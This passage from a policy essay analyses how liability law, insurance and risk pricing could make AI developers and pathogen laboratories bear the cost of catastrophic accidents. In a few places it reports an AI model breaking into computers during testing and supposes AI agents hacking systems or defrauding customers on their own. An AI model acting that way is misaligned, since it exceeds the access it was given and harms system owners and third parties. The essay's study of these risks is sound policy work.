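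People injured in a disaster, or the families of those killed, would not face this obstacle, but they would still have to prove that the developer was careless. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's files. A court can order a developer to hand over relevant documents, but only once someone has sued.

Product liability can be easier for victims because some versions do not require proof of carelessness. The victim must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, whereas a design defect, the more likely problem with an AI model, affects the whole product line. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than consumers would reasonably expect. Others ask whether a better design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

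Even product liability would not help the security company, because it generally depends on someone having supplied a product commercially, and Anthropic was testing its own model. Ramakrishnan points out that it would also fail to cover many harms from stolen models and from models that developers give away. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* explains that tracing harm to a defect can also be difficult.

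Courts have begun to consider these questions in cases about chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, killed himself. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and accepted that the app could be a product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed that decision. In other cases, families accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing into a week to release a model before a rival did.

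These lawsuits show that existing law can reach AI developers. But the alleged victims include customers, and Trout argues that markets already help to discipline companies over accidents that harm their own customers. Parents who hear about such a case can cancel a subscription, but a stranger harmed by someone else's use of a model cannot put that pressure on the company.

### When the developer and the user both shaped the act

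Suppose a developer supplies a well-made model to a university, which carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient dies. Ramakrishnan thinks a court should hold the university responsible but not the developer, unless the developer had reason to expect such carelessness. He also would not hold a developer liable if its model taught someone to program and that person later used the skill to steal. The answer is less clear if the developer knew that its model could plan an attack and left out a cheap safeguard. In many states a jury could then divide the damages between the developer and the user, but there are few precedents for how to do so.

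The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a model breaks into a computer on its own. Stanciuc reported Weil's warning that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. Ramakrishnan sees a similar gap in some civil claims. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the fraud may not count as the developer's own act, and ordinary negligence law may not cover the customer's financial loss. California does bar defendants in civil cases from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously.

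Several important questions still have no settled answer in American courts:

- whether an AI model is a product or a service
- how far a developer must guard against deliberate misuse by others
- whether it must take care to prevent purely financial or emotional harm
- whether a serious malfunction is enough evidence of carelessness to put before a jury

Ramakrishnan wants courts to answer yes to the last question, and also to the third when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. Judges could do this without a new statute, since tort law has often developed case by case. But they can rule only when a suitable case reaches them, and a settlement like the one in the Garcia case postpones the answer.

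Congress could act sooner. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The sponsors of both proposals seem to find existing law inadequate, or at least too uncertain.

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in November 2026 tests whether existing law can prevent a catastrophe as well as punish one. Public Citizen and other nonprofits are asking a court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to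 Frontier AI Development* (2026). If they win, a judge would have much of the power that supporters of licensing want to give a regulator, but without a regulator's staff or technical knowledge.

The European Union has dropped part of its attempt to settle some of the same questions by statute. The AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful behaviour. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

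Europeans will still have stronger product claims than most Americans. A separate directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, and courts can presume a defect if the technical evidence is too complex. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. If an AI model broke into a company's computers, the company would have to rely on national law, which the abandoned directive was meant to make easier to use.

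## Whether the risk can be estimated well enough to price

Adding a project's expected harm to its grant request, setting an insurance premium and calculating the punitive damages Weil proposes all require estimates of how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Specialists have published both estimates for one kind of pathogen research, the experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. Their estimates of the probability differ by a factor of tens of millions. But all of them are products of the same few quantities, so a reader can find the steps at which they disagree.

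### From one infected worker to a pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated how many deaths to expect each year from one laboratory working with a virulent, transmissible flu virus. Their calculation is

i × s × a × N × f

- i is the chance that a worker becomes infected during the year.
- s is the chance that the infection spreads widely.
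- a is the share of the world's population that a flu pandemic infects.
- N is the world's population, then about 7 billion.
- f is the share of infected people who die.

The figure for i came from American records of "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government regulates. Between 2004 and 2010 there were four infections at biosafety level 3 in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. The true rate at level 3 was probably higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories at levels 2 and 4. A federal research institute's laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% a year for each full-time worker.

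Lipsitch and Inglesby took s, the chance that a laboratory infection would spread widely, from models, because the virus had never infected anyone and so had no accident record. One simulation gave 10–20%, and simpler models gave 5–60%. They treated wide spread as a pandemic because nobody has ever stopped a readily transmissible flu from going global once it was widespread. Multiplying s by i, the chance of a laboratory infection per laboratory-year, gave a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

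Past flu pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population. The fatality rate, f, ranged from 1%, for a much weakened virus, to 60%, roughly the recorded death rate among people with H5N1. The published estimates are that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and that the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

The lower figures are inconsistent, since 0.01% of 2 million is 200, not 2,000. The "2 million" is almost certainly a misprint for 20 million, because the article's inputs give a minimum of about 17 million deaths (24% of 7 billion people, of whom 1% die). Using 20 million also gives exactly the expected toll of 2,000 and the article's other low figure, 10,000 deaths per worker-year.

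### Newer accident records

Later reviews have found many more accidents, but have seldom established how much laboratory work was being done at the time. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, counted 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. Nobody knows how many laboratories were operating over that period or how many leaks went unreported, so a leak rate cannot be calculated from the count. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021, 69.3% of which involved procedural errors by staff.

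Canada's data come closer to giving a rate, because facilities that handle these pathogens need a licence and must report accidents. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.5 exposure incidents per 1,000 active licences in 2024. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024, of whom 36 became infected. That is four infections a year. If the number of licences stayed at roughly 1,050 over that period, the annual rate was about 0.4% per licence.

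This is close to the American 0.2%, but the similarity is partly a coincidence. More than half of the people affected worked in hospitals, and the licences cover many microbes far milder than H5N1. The Canadian system does not collect working hours or the size of the workforce, so nobody can calculate a rate per worker.

### Other estimates of the same risk

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, started from the same American records but considered a whole research programme. If ten laboratories work for ten years, each with a 0.2% chance of an escape per year, the chance of at least one escape is

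1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ = 18%

They put the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic at 1–30%, depending on how contagious the virus is, how the worker commutes and whether infected acquaintances go into quarantine in time. The chance that the whole programme starts a pandemic is then about 0.2–5%. They count every infection as an escape, although Merler, Ajelli and colleagues note in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) that none of the infections in the American records spread to anyone else.

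Klotz and Sylvester also give a worst case of 27%, which assumes a rate of 2.4% a year instead of 0.2%. The higher rate comes from an official assessment of a planned laboratory for animal diseases in Kansas. That rate is a poor guide to flu research because foot-and-mouth virus can reach livestock without infecting any worker, as it probably did through the drains at Pirbright.

Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy the government hired during the funding pause, produced a lower range. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research at 0.002–0.1% for the whole United States. The top of that national range equals the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a single laboratory. Gryphon estimated that an outbreak of an ordinary flu strain from a laboratory could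 kill 4 million to 80 million people.

### How Fouchier reached 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier calculated that a worker in his Rotterdam laboratory would become infected and pass the virus on less than once in 33 billion years. He called this risk "negligible", since the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

The figure is for an infection that reaches at least one other person; a pandemic would be rarer still. The figure is the pessimistic end of his range, which extends to 400 billion years, and it applies to one facility to which ten people had access.

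Fouchier started with the same American records as his critics, then lowered the estimate in seven steps. His final estimate is about 40 million times lower than the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

| Step | Reduction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, per person with access | 14 times | American records |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times | Assumption |
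| Vaccinating staff | 3 times | Flu vaccines are about 65% effective |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | The drugs are about 80% effective |
| Less virus shed by treated and vaccinated workers | 100 times | Assumption, citing clinical and animal studies |
| Quarantine | 100 times | One contact or none instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times | Assumption |

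The first step relies on there being no viral infections among those recorded. But finding no cases does not show that the rate is close to zero. *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) points out that the true rate could be as high as three divided by the number of laboratory-years, or 0.15%, which is only slightly below the 0.2% they had used. Viruses had also infected workers in high-containment laboratories elsewhere, including in Singapore, Taiwan and China.

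They call the factor of ten for better equipment arbitrary, though they agree that such equipment deserves some credit. Testing the factor would mean showing that these laboratories have an infection rate of no more than 0.02% a year. By the same rule of three, that would take 15,000 laboratory-years without an infection, or 150 years for a hundred laboratories.

Some of the other steps count the same protection twice. Many workers in the American records were already vaccinated or received prompt treatment, so the 0.2% partly reflects those measures. Lipsitch and Inglesby also think that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

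Their most important objection is that quarantine and emergency treatment work only if somebody notices the exposure. In three accidents at American government laboratories, staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. The later Canadian data support this objection. The route of infection was unknown for 11 of the 36 infected people, and only four received preventive treatment within a week of exposure. Most of those facilities lacked alarms and isolators like Rotterdam's, but such equipment would not help if the accident happened in another building.

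Fouchier's result changes greatly if even a small share of infections goes unnoticed. Merler and colleagues' simulation, as quoted by Klotz and Sylvester, gave a 5–15% chance that nobody would detect an escape. Vaccination is the only protection left when an infection goes unnoticed, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess is that it makes a worker 40% less infectious. If 5% of infections go unnoticed, reduced shedding and quarantine could lower the chance of onward spread by a factor of at most about 34, instead of 10,000. This correction alone reduces Fouchier's figure from 33 billion years to about 110 million.

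Fouchier argues, with some force, that ferret viruses may spread poorly among people and that the 60% death rate for H5N1 leaves out mild cases that no doctor saw. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that poor spread among people would weaken the case for the experiments, which were meant to show which natural viruses might start a human pandemic. If only a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to people, the estimated risk would fall by three quarters, which is small compared with a factor of 40 million. Health agencies watching for the same mutations in nature would also be misled three times out of four.

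### The price of one laboratory-year

Each estimate implies a yearly charge if an expected death is valued at $10 million, the official American value of a statistical life used earlier. Gryphon's range is for the whole country, so the table divides it among the 18 federally funded projects that, according to Lipsitch and Inglesby, might have been subject to the funding pause. Fouchier gave no death toll, so his row uses his critics' figures and treats every onward infection as a pandemic. The last column shows an insurer's expected payout if the law capped liability at $10 billion, a limit that the damages from any of these pandemics would reach.

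| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per year | Deaths | Full yearly charge | Expected payout with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.01–0.1% | 20 million–1.4 billion | $20 billion–$14 trillion | $1 million–$10 million |
| Klotz and Sylvester, without their worst case | 0.002–0.06% | 100 million | $20 billion–$600 billion | $200,000–$6 million |
| Gryphon, from Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 0.0001–0.006% | 4 million–80 million | $44 million–$44 billion | $11,000–$560,000 |
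| Fouchier | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 20 million–1.4 billion | $500–$420,000 | 3–30 cents |

The full charge for one laboratory in one year therefore ranges from $500 to $14 trillion. The upper figure is close to one estimate of the economic cost of Covid-19, $16 trillion. Even the misprint in the 2014 article would matter, because using 2 million deaths instead of 20 million would lower the minimum charge based on the article's estimate from $20 billion to $2 billion.

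Most of the victims would live outside the United States, where many governments put a lower value on preventing a death. Using a hundredth of the American value would divide every full charge by 100, giving a range of $5 billion to $140 billion.

A grant panel may be able to decide whether to fund a project even though no funder could choose a sensible charge from the middle of such a range. Suppose a year of experiments should produce knowledge worth $10 million more than the work costs. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would be a loss of $200 trillion, so the panel should refuse the project if its yearly chance of causing one is above 1 in 20 million. Fouchier's estimate is far below that limit, but all the others are well above it, including Gryphon's lowest, about 1 in 900,000. The panel would refuse the project whether the charge was $44 million or $14 trillion, so only the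 disagreement between Fouchier and everyone else affects its decision.

The panel would also have to be very confident in Fouchier's estimate to approve the work. If it gave the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates a 1% chance of being right, the expected harm would be at least $200 million a year. It would have to be more than 99.95% confident in Fouchier's estimate to bring the expected harm below $10 million a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue more generally that when a catastrophe seems extremely unlikely, greater uncertainty usually means greater risk.

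This reasoning gives a lot of influence to whoever publishes the most alarming estimate, and Klotz and Sylvester's worst case shows that pessimists can rely on weak assumptions too. The decision is also less clear with a lower value of life. At a hundredth of the American figure, the limit rises to 1 in 200,000, which is within Gryphon's range.

Under a cap, an insurer does not need to estimate how many people would die. It still has to choose between pricing the risk at a few cents and at $10 million, and claims would probably be too rare to show which is right. If each of 18 projects had a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year, one would occur about every 55 years, or about every 550 years if the chance were 0.01%. An insurer would probably start from the higher estimates and add a margin for uncertainty. It could learn faster from infections and near misses, but these would only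 help it estimate i, and most of the disagreement with Fouchier is about what happens after an infection.

A charge based on expected deaths would also be the same for a 1-in-10,000 chance of 20 million deaths as for the certain loss of 2,000 lives. Many people would fear the first much more. Selgelid argues that policy on this research should reflect the public's attitudes to risk, which accident records cannot show.

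### What AI has instead of accident records

Frontier AI developers have fairly good data on some small incidents. Anthropic first found three break-ins in its test records, about one in every 47,000 runs. Laboratory safety researchers often lack data that includes both the number of accidents and the amount of activity that produced them. Even Anthropic's count was too low, since a fourth break-in was discovered later.

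The count corresponds to i in the laboratory calculation, but there is no equivalent of s, the chance that a small failure becomes a disaster. Epidemiologists can model how flu spreads because they have watched it spread many times. Nobody has watched a break-in by an AI system develop into a catastrophe, so anyone pricing that risk has to use other evidence.

Expert surveys are the simplest substitute, but their estimates may be unreliable. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, participants gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, or about 0.02% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie later estimated the risk from Gryphon's work on accidents and misuse. Their highest figure was 0.00008% a year, more than 250 times lower. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey also covered weapons made by governments, and the calculation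 relied on an admittedly arbitrary guess that 1 pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction. Even so, a charge based on the survey would be hundreds of times larger than one based on the calculation. Surveys of AI researchers have the same weakness, and there is no accident model like Gryphon's to compare them with.

An insurer can learn from a capability test whether a model helps an attacker, but not how many attackers there are or how often they would succeed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses an exercise by the research organisation RAND, published in 2024, in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a language model of that time made little difference to their plans, but current models are far more capable. Testers also cannot foresee every use that customers will find for a model after its release.

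Better incident records would help insurers estimate the smaller losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes incident data and catastrophe models in its plan for AI insurance, but warns that traditional actuarial methods will struggle to keep up with the technology. Standard definitions also take time to develop. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let researchers count the harm done by drugs.

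They think the deeper difficulty with AI is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and what it costs. With AI, some of the events that need a probability may be ones nobody has thought of.

Their paper starts from a standard insurance model. If N disasters happen in a period and the losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

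X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

and the average total is the expected number of disasters multiplied by the average loss. To use the model, an insurer needs some idea of both. The paper divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An insurer who relies only on past losses gives the last two groups a probability of zero.

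Suppose recorded AI incidents cost $5 million a year, and analysts describe three possible disasters, each with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss from the three disasters is $300 million a year. A price based only on recorded incidents would leave out 98% of the known expected loss, as well as an unknown amount from disasters no one has identified.

### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

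The American government already makes insurers estimate losses from events that have never happened. Under the terrorism insurance programme, which began after the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury issues a "data call" each year that sets out a detailed scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them.

*Dark Speculation* reproduces a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and claims for injured workers. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider.

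In August 2026 Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two co-authors proposed in AI Frontiers that the government run an exercise for AI catastrophes similar to the existing terrorism programme. Officials would write the scenarios, and insurers would estimate the losses using their existing staff and models. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. By one estimate more than 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in the 2023 scenario exercises run by the Lloyd's insurance market.

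Carpenter and his co-authors expect benefits even if the loss estimates are poor, because describing a disaster in detail makes people think about how to prevent it. They also answer critics who say that AI disasters could be too large and too varied for the method. They argue that a pandemic or a long power cut does much the same damage whether or not AI helped cause it, so insurers could reuse existing estimates. They add that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that a market for terrorism insurance now exists.

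A price requires estimates of both the size of a loss and its probability, but the terrorism comparison helps only with the size. The Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack has happened and asks how much they would pay. The bird flu estimates suggest that probability is harder to estimate, since the highest and lowest death tolls differ by a factor of 350, while the highest and lowest probabilities differ by a factor of hundreds of millions. Unlike the terrorism programme, the 2025 paper's approach includes asking underwriters for probabilities, but they would have no more experience of AI disasters than anyone else.

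The answers would also leave out much of the harm to outsiders, because insurers report only what they and the government would owe under existing policies. In the Atlanta scenario, a shop assistant exposed at work would add to the workers' compensation estimate, but a retired neighbour exposed at home would not. A charge meant to internalise the risk would have to count the harm to both.

Detailed scenarios can also mislead insurers who do estimate probabilities. Carpenter and his co-authors argue that careful underwriting would calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would assign a low probability to a story that depends on many unlikely steps. The exact bombing in the Atlanta scenario, on that corner at that hour, has practically no chance of happening, but the price should reflect the chance of any similar attack in any city. Analysts who priced ten such stories and added up the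 results could badly underestimate a danger that might take thousands of forms. They would need to treat each story as an example of a wider class and estimate the probability of that class.

The 2025 paper recommends that the people who write the scenarios be independent of those who price them. That seems wise, since someone who has spent months making a disaster scenario convincing is a poor judge of its probability.

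### A rough number or none

The bird flu dispute partly supports Farquhar and colleagues' preference for a very uncertain figure over an implicit zero. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that long qualitative arguments had not brought the two sides closer, and offered their figures so that others could challenge and modify them. Within six weeks Fouchier had done so, and his critics had replied step by step. They still disagreed, but readers can now see that much of the dispute depends on whether anyone would notice an infected worker. That gives outsiders something more specific to check than a general assurance that a laboratory is safe.

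The estimates for the planned laboratory in Kansas show how a precise figure could mislead an official into thinking that a risk had been measured. The Department of Homeland Security's first assessment implied a chance of nearly 70% that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection during the building's 50-year life. The department later revised this to 0.11%. With a loss of $9 billion, the lowest figure in the first assessment, the expected harm would be about $200 million a year on the first estimate and $200,000 on the second. The National Research Council reviewed both assessments and said the new figure relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates", as Klotz and Sylvester report.

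False precision is most dangerous when the estimate comes from someone who wants a particular answer. The department wanted to build its laboratory, and Fouchier, who disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent, wanted to restart his experiments. An AI developer estimating the risk of its own model would have a similar interest in the result, and outsiders could not see most of its evidence. An independent reviewer can remove some of the bias, as the National Research Council did, but only if the organisation shows each step of the calculation.

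Even with honest reviewers, the evidence is too weak to support a single price for a flu experiment or an AI model, but it can support a minimum. If reviewers rejected Fouchier's figure but accepted the rest of the table, they could charge each project $44 million a year, and every remaining estimate would be at least that high. Few laboratories would pay it, so the charge would work much like a ban on the riskiest experiments.

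A minimum charge for AI would be harder to defend, because experts have not published comparable step-by-step estimates to choose from. Suppose their estimates of one developer's yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. A minimum charge based on the lowest estimate would be $10 million a year, a small expense for a company worth $500 billion, even though the expected harm might be $10 billion. That would be closer to the expected harm than no charge, but it could still do damage if the company or the officials collecting it took payment as proof that the risk was under control.

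## Whether anyone can pay, and whether insurers make their clients safer

Even if a risk is priced accurately, victims will not be compensated unless someone has enough money to pay their claims. Insurance might still be worth requiring if it made laboratories and companies more careful, including about disasters too large for it to cover.

### The money available

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the economic cost of Covid-19 to the United States was $16 trillion. Nearly half of that was lost output, and most of the rest was the value of lost lives and health. No court would award damages for all of it, but it suggests how much a pandemic from a laboratory could cost.

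Harvard, the richest American university, had an endowment of about $57 billion in June 2025, and donors have restricted the use of most of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it published the prospectus for its share offering in October. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers together had $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024.

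| Who might pay | Money available | Share of a $1 trillion disaster | Share of Covid-19's $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | $57 billion | 6% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | $131 billion | 13% | 0.8% |
| All reinsurers | $715 billion | 72% | 4% |

The reinsurers' capital figures are the most misleading, because that capital already backs their coverage of hurricanes, earthquakes and many other risks. They could not commit all of it to one laboratory or one AI model.

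Anthropic's money isn't set aside for victims either. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $750 billion, some of which require minimum payments regardless of demand. If one of its models did $1 trillion of damage and its customers left, its computing suppliers could claim the full $750 billion in bankruptcy alongside the victims. If all claims ranked equally, the victims would then receive about 7 cents per dollar lost, instead of the 13 cents they would receive without the suppliers' claims. The suppliers' actual claims would probably be smaller, because they could resell much of the computing power.

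The company has since sold shares in an offering worth $81.3 billion. But existing shareholders were also selling, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company receives nothing from their sales.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic doubts that insurance could cover the losses from a catastrophic AI incident. It warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and that insurers may lack the expertise (EconoTimes 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It also told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

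Companies selling shares list every risk they can think of, partly so that investors cannot later accuse them of hiding one. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages, so its warning about insurance is not evidence that the company has measured its worst possible loss. But the warning is consistent with the arithmetic above, and Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus as a whole plays down the danger.

A copyright case is a rare example of a frontier developer having to pay a large claim. In July 2026 a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers over its use of pirated copies of their books, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too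 big*, 2026). The company's share offering made the last $450 million due within 30 days (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026).

The shortfall may have arisen because liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, not because insurers lacked the money. The authors were still paid, because the settlement was only about 1% of the company's cash. For a claim of this size, a rich developer's own money matters more than its insurance, but a trillion-dollar claim would exhaust both.

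### When every claim arrives at once

Insurers can normally promise far more than they own because their clients rarely all claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 billion claim. It will pay $1 billion a year on average. If the risks are independent, more than five companies will claim in the same year only about once in 1,900 years, so $5 billion is nearly always enough.

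If all 100 companies use the same AI model and claim only when that model fails, the insurer still pays an average of $1 billion a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. It needs twenty times as much capital to honour the same policies.

More clients would not solve the problem. If σ is the standard deviation of each client's loss and ρ is the correlation between any two clients, the standard deviation of the average loss among n clients is

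σ√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

As the number of clients, n, grows, the standard deviation of their average loss falls towards σ√ρ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single client's loss and ρ is the correlation between any two clients' losses. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below about a third of σ.

Correlation also raises the price of insurance, because investors expect a return on the capital that an insurer holds in reserve. If they want 8% a year, a $5 billion reserve costs the insurer $400 million a year and a $100 billion reserve costs it $8 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year in both cases, but the 100 companies would have to pay a total of $1.4 billion in the first and $9 billion in the second, and many would prefer to go without cover.

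A pandemic is the extreme case, because it reaches every country and nearly every line of business within months. In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic also cut the value of the shares that insurers owned, just as claims began to arrive.

### What catastrophe bonds add

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors lend money, which a trustee keeps in safe assets, and earn a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes to the insurer; otherwise the investors get it back. The money is set aside before the disaster, unlike the nuclear industry's second layer of cover, which operators pay only afterwards. Investors had about $50 billion in these bonds at the end of 2024. The market could grow much larger, since pension funds and other large investors have far more assets than reinsurers do.

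Most of these bonds cover storms and earthquakes, but in 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds to pay for help to poor countries. The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because the rules also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Covid-19 met the conditions only at the end of March 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world. The bonds and some related contracts then paid about $196 million, roughly an eighty-thousandth of Cutler and Summers' estimate.

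A bond for AI disasters would need a similar rule, and it would be hard to write one that covered disasters nobody has imagined. Investors might also demand very high interest if they expected the same disaster to ruin their other investments, many of which are now in technology companies.

Bonds produce a public price for the risk. If investors accept a return 5 percentage points above that of a safe investment, they presumably think the chance of losing their money is below 5% a year. But a pension fund that owns a small share of a bond is unlikely to send anyone to inspect a laboratory.

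### The retreat from AI

American insurers excluded pollution from their standard business liability policy in 1986, after a series of large claims. Some are now excluding AI. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors. An executive at Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not a fault in an AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at once.

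Others have begun to sell cover made for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla started selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused when an AI tool fails to work as expected. The company that employs Trout combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard. These products are mostly for businesses that use AI or sell tools built on it, and their limits are far below the losses a catastrophe would cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. That is less than a three-thousandth of the losses from a trillion-dollar disaster, and one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower.

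In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis for the Washington research centre CSIS, Allen (2026) treats the shortage of cover mainly as a threat to AI adoption. He proposes government policies to build a strong insurance market and make insurance "an accelerator, not a brake". This aim differs from internalising the risk, because a subsidy that made cover cheap would speed adoption even if the premium left out most of the harm to third parties.

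Insurers' retreat from covering AI may move some losses back to developers. A hospital whose policy excludes AI has reason to ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to pay if something goes wrong. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some indemnities with no upper limit. But third parties who might be harmed have no contract with the developer in which to ask for one.

### How an insurer can change a client's behaviour

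An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has several ways to prevent them. It can offer a lower premium to a laboratory that installs better filters. It can send inspectors, or refuse to pay if staff ignored a condition of the policy, such as keeping waste-treatment equipment in working order. Insurers sometimes finance safety research or lobby governments for stricter rules. They can also refuse to insure, but this only stops the work if the law or a customer requires cover. Anthropic, for example, continued developing models after telling investors that its insurance might be inadequate.

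Whatever insurers do to make their clients safer has to outweigh moral hazard, the weaker incentive to prevent accidents that comes with being insured. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a $1 billion accident, and a precaution would halve that chance. Without insurance, the precaution saves the developer an expected $5 million a year. With a policy that has a $100 million deductible and a fixed premium, it saves only $500,000. If the insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium by its full value, the saving returns to $5 million. So when a client could have paid for the accident out of its own assets, even a perfect insurer only restores the incentive that insurance took away.

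The balance is better for catastrophes because they would bankrupt the client with or without insurance. If the same developer had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a $2 billion policy, halving the risk would still be worth $25 million to it, plus up to $1 million in lower premiums.

That extra million matters more if the developer is overconfident. Executives who believe the chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 would value the precaution at only $250,000. An insurer with a more accurate estimate would still take up to $1 million off the premium, making the precaution worth up to five times as much to them. Trout likewise concludes that insurance helps most where an accident would be catastrophic and would harm people other than customers, because market pressure does least to prevent such accidents and people misjudge their risk most.

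Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers use these tools well. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue gave the favourable account in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They compared insurers to regulators, because both must work out which precautions are worthwhile, and to courts, because both must establish what happened and who caused it. Insurers also have claims data from many clients and lose money if they misread it. They have written safety codes, audited their clients and spread good practice among them.
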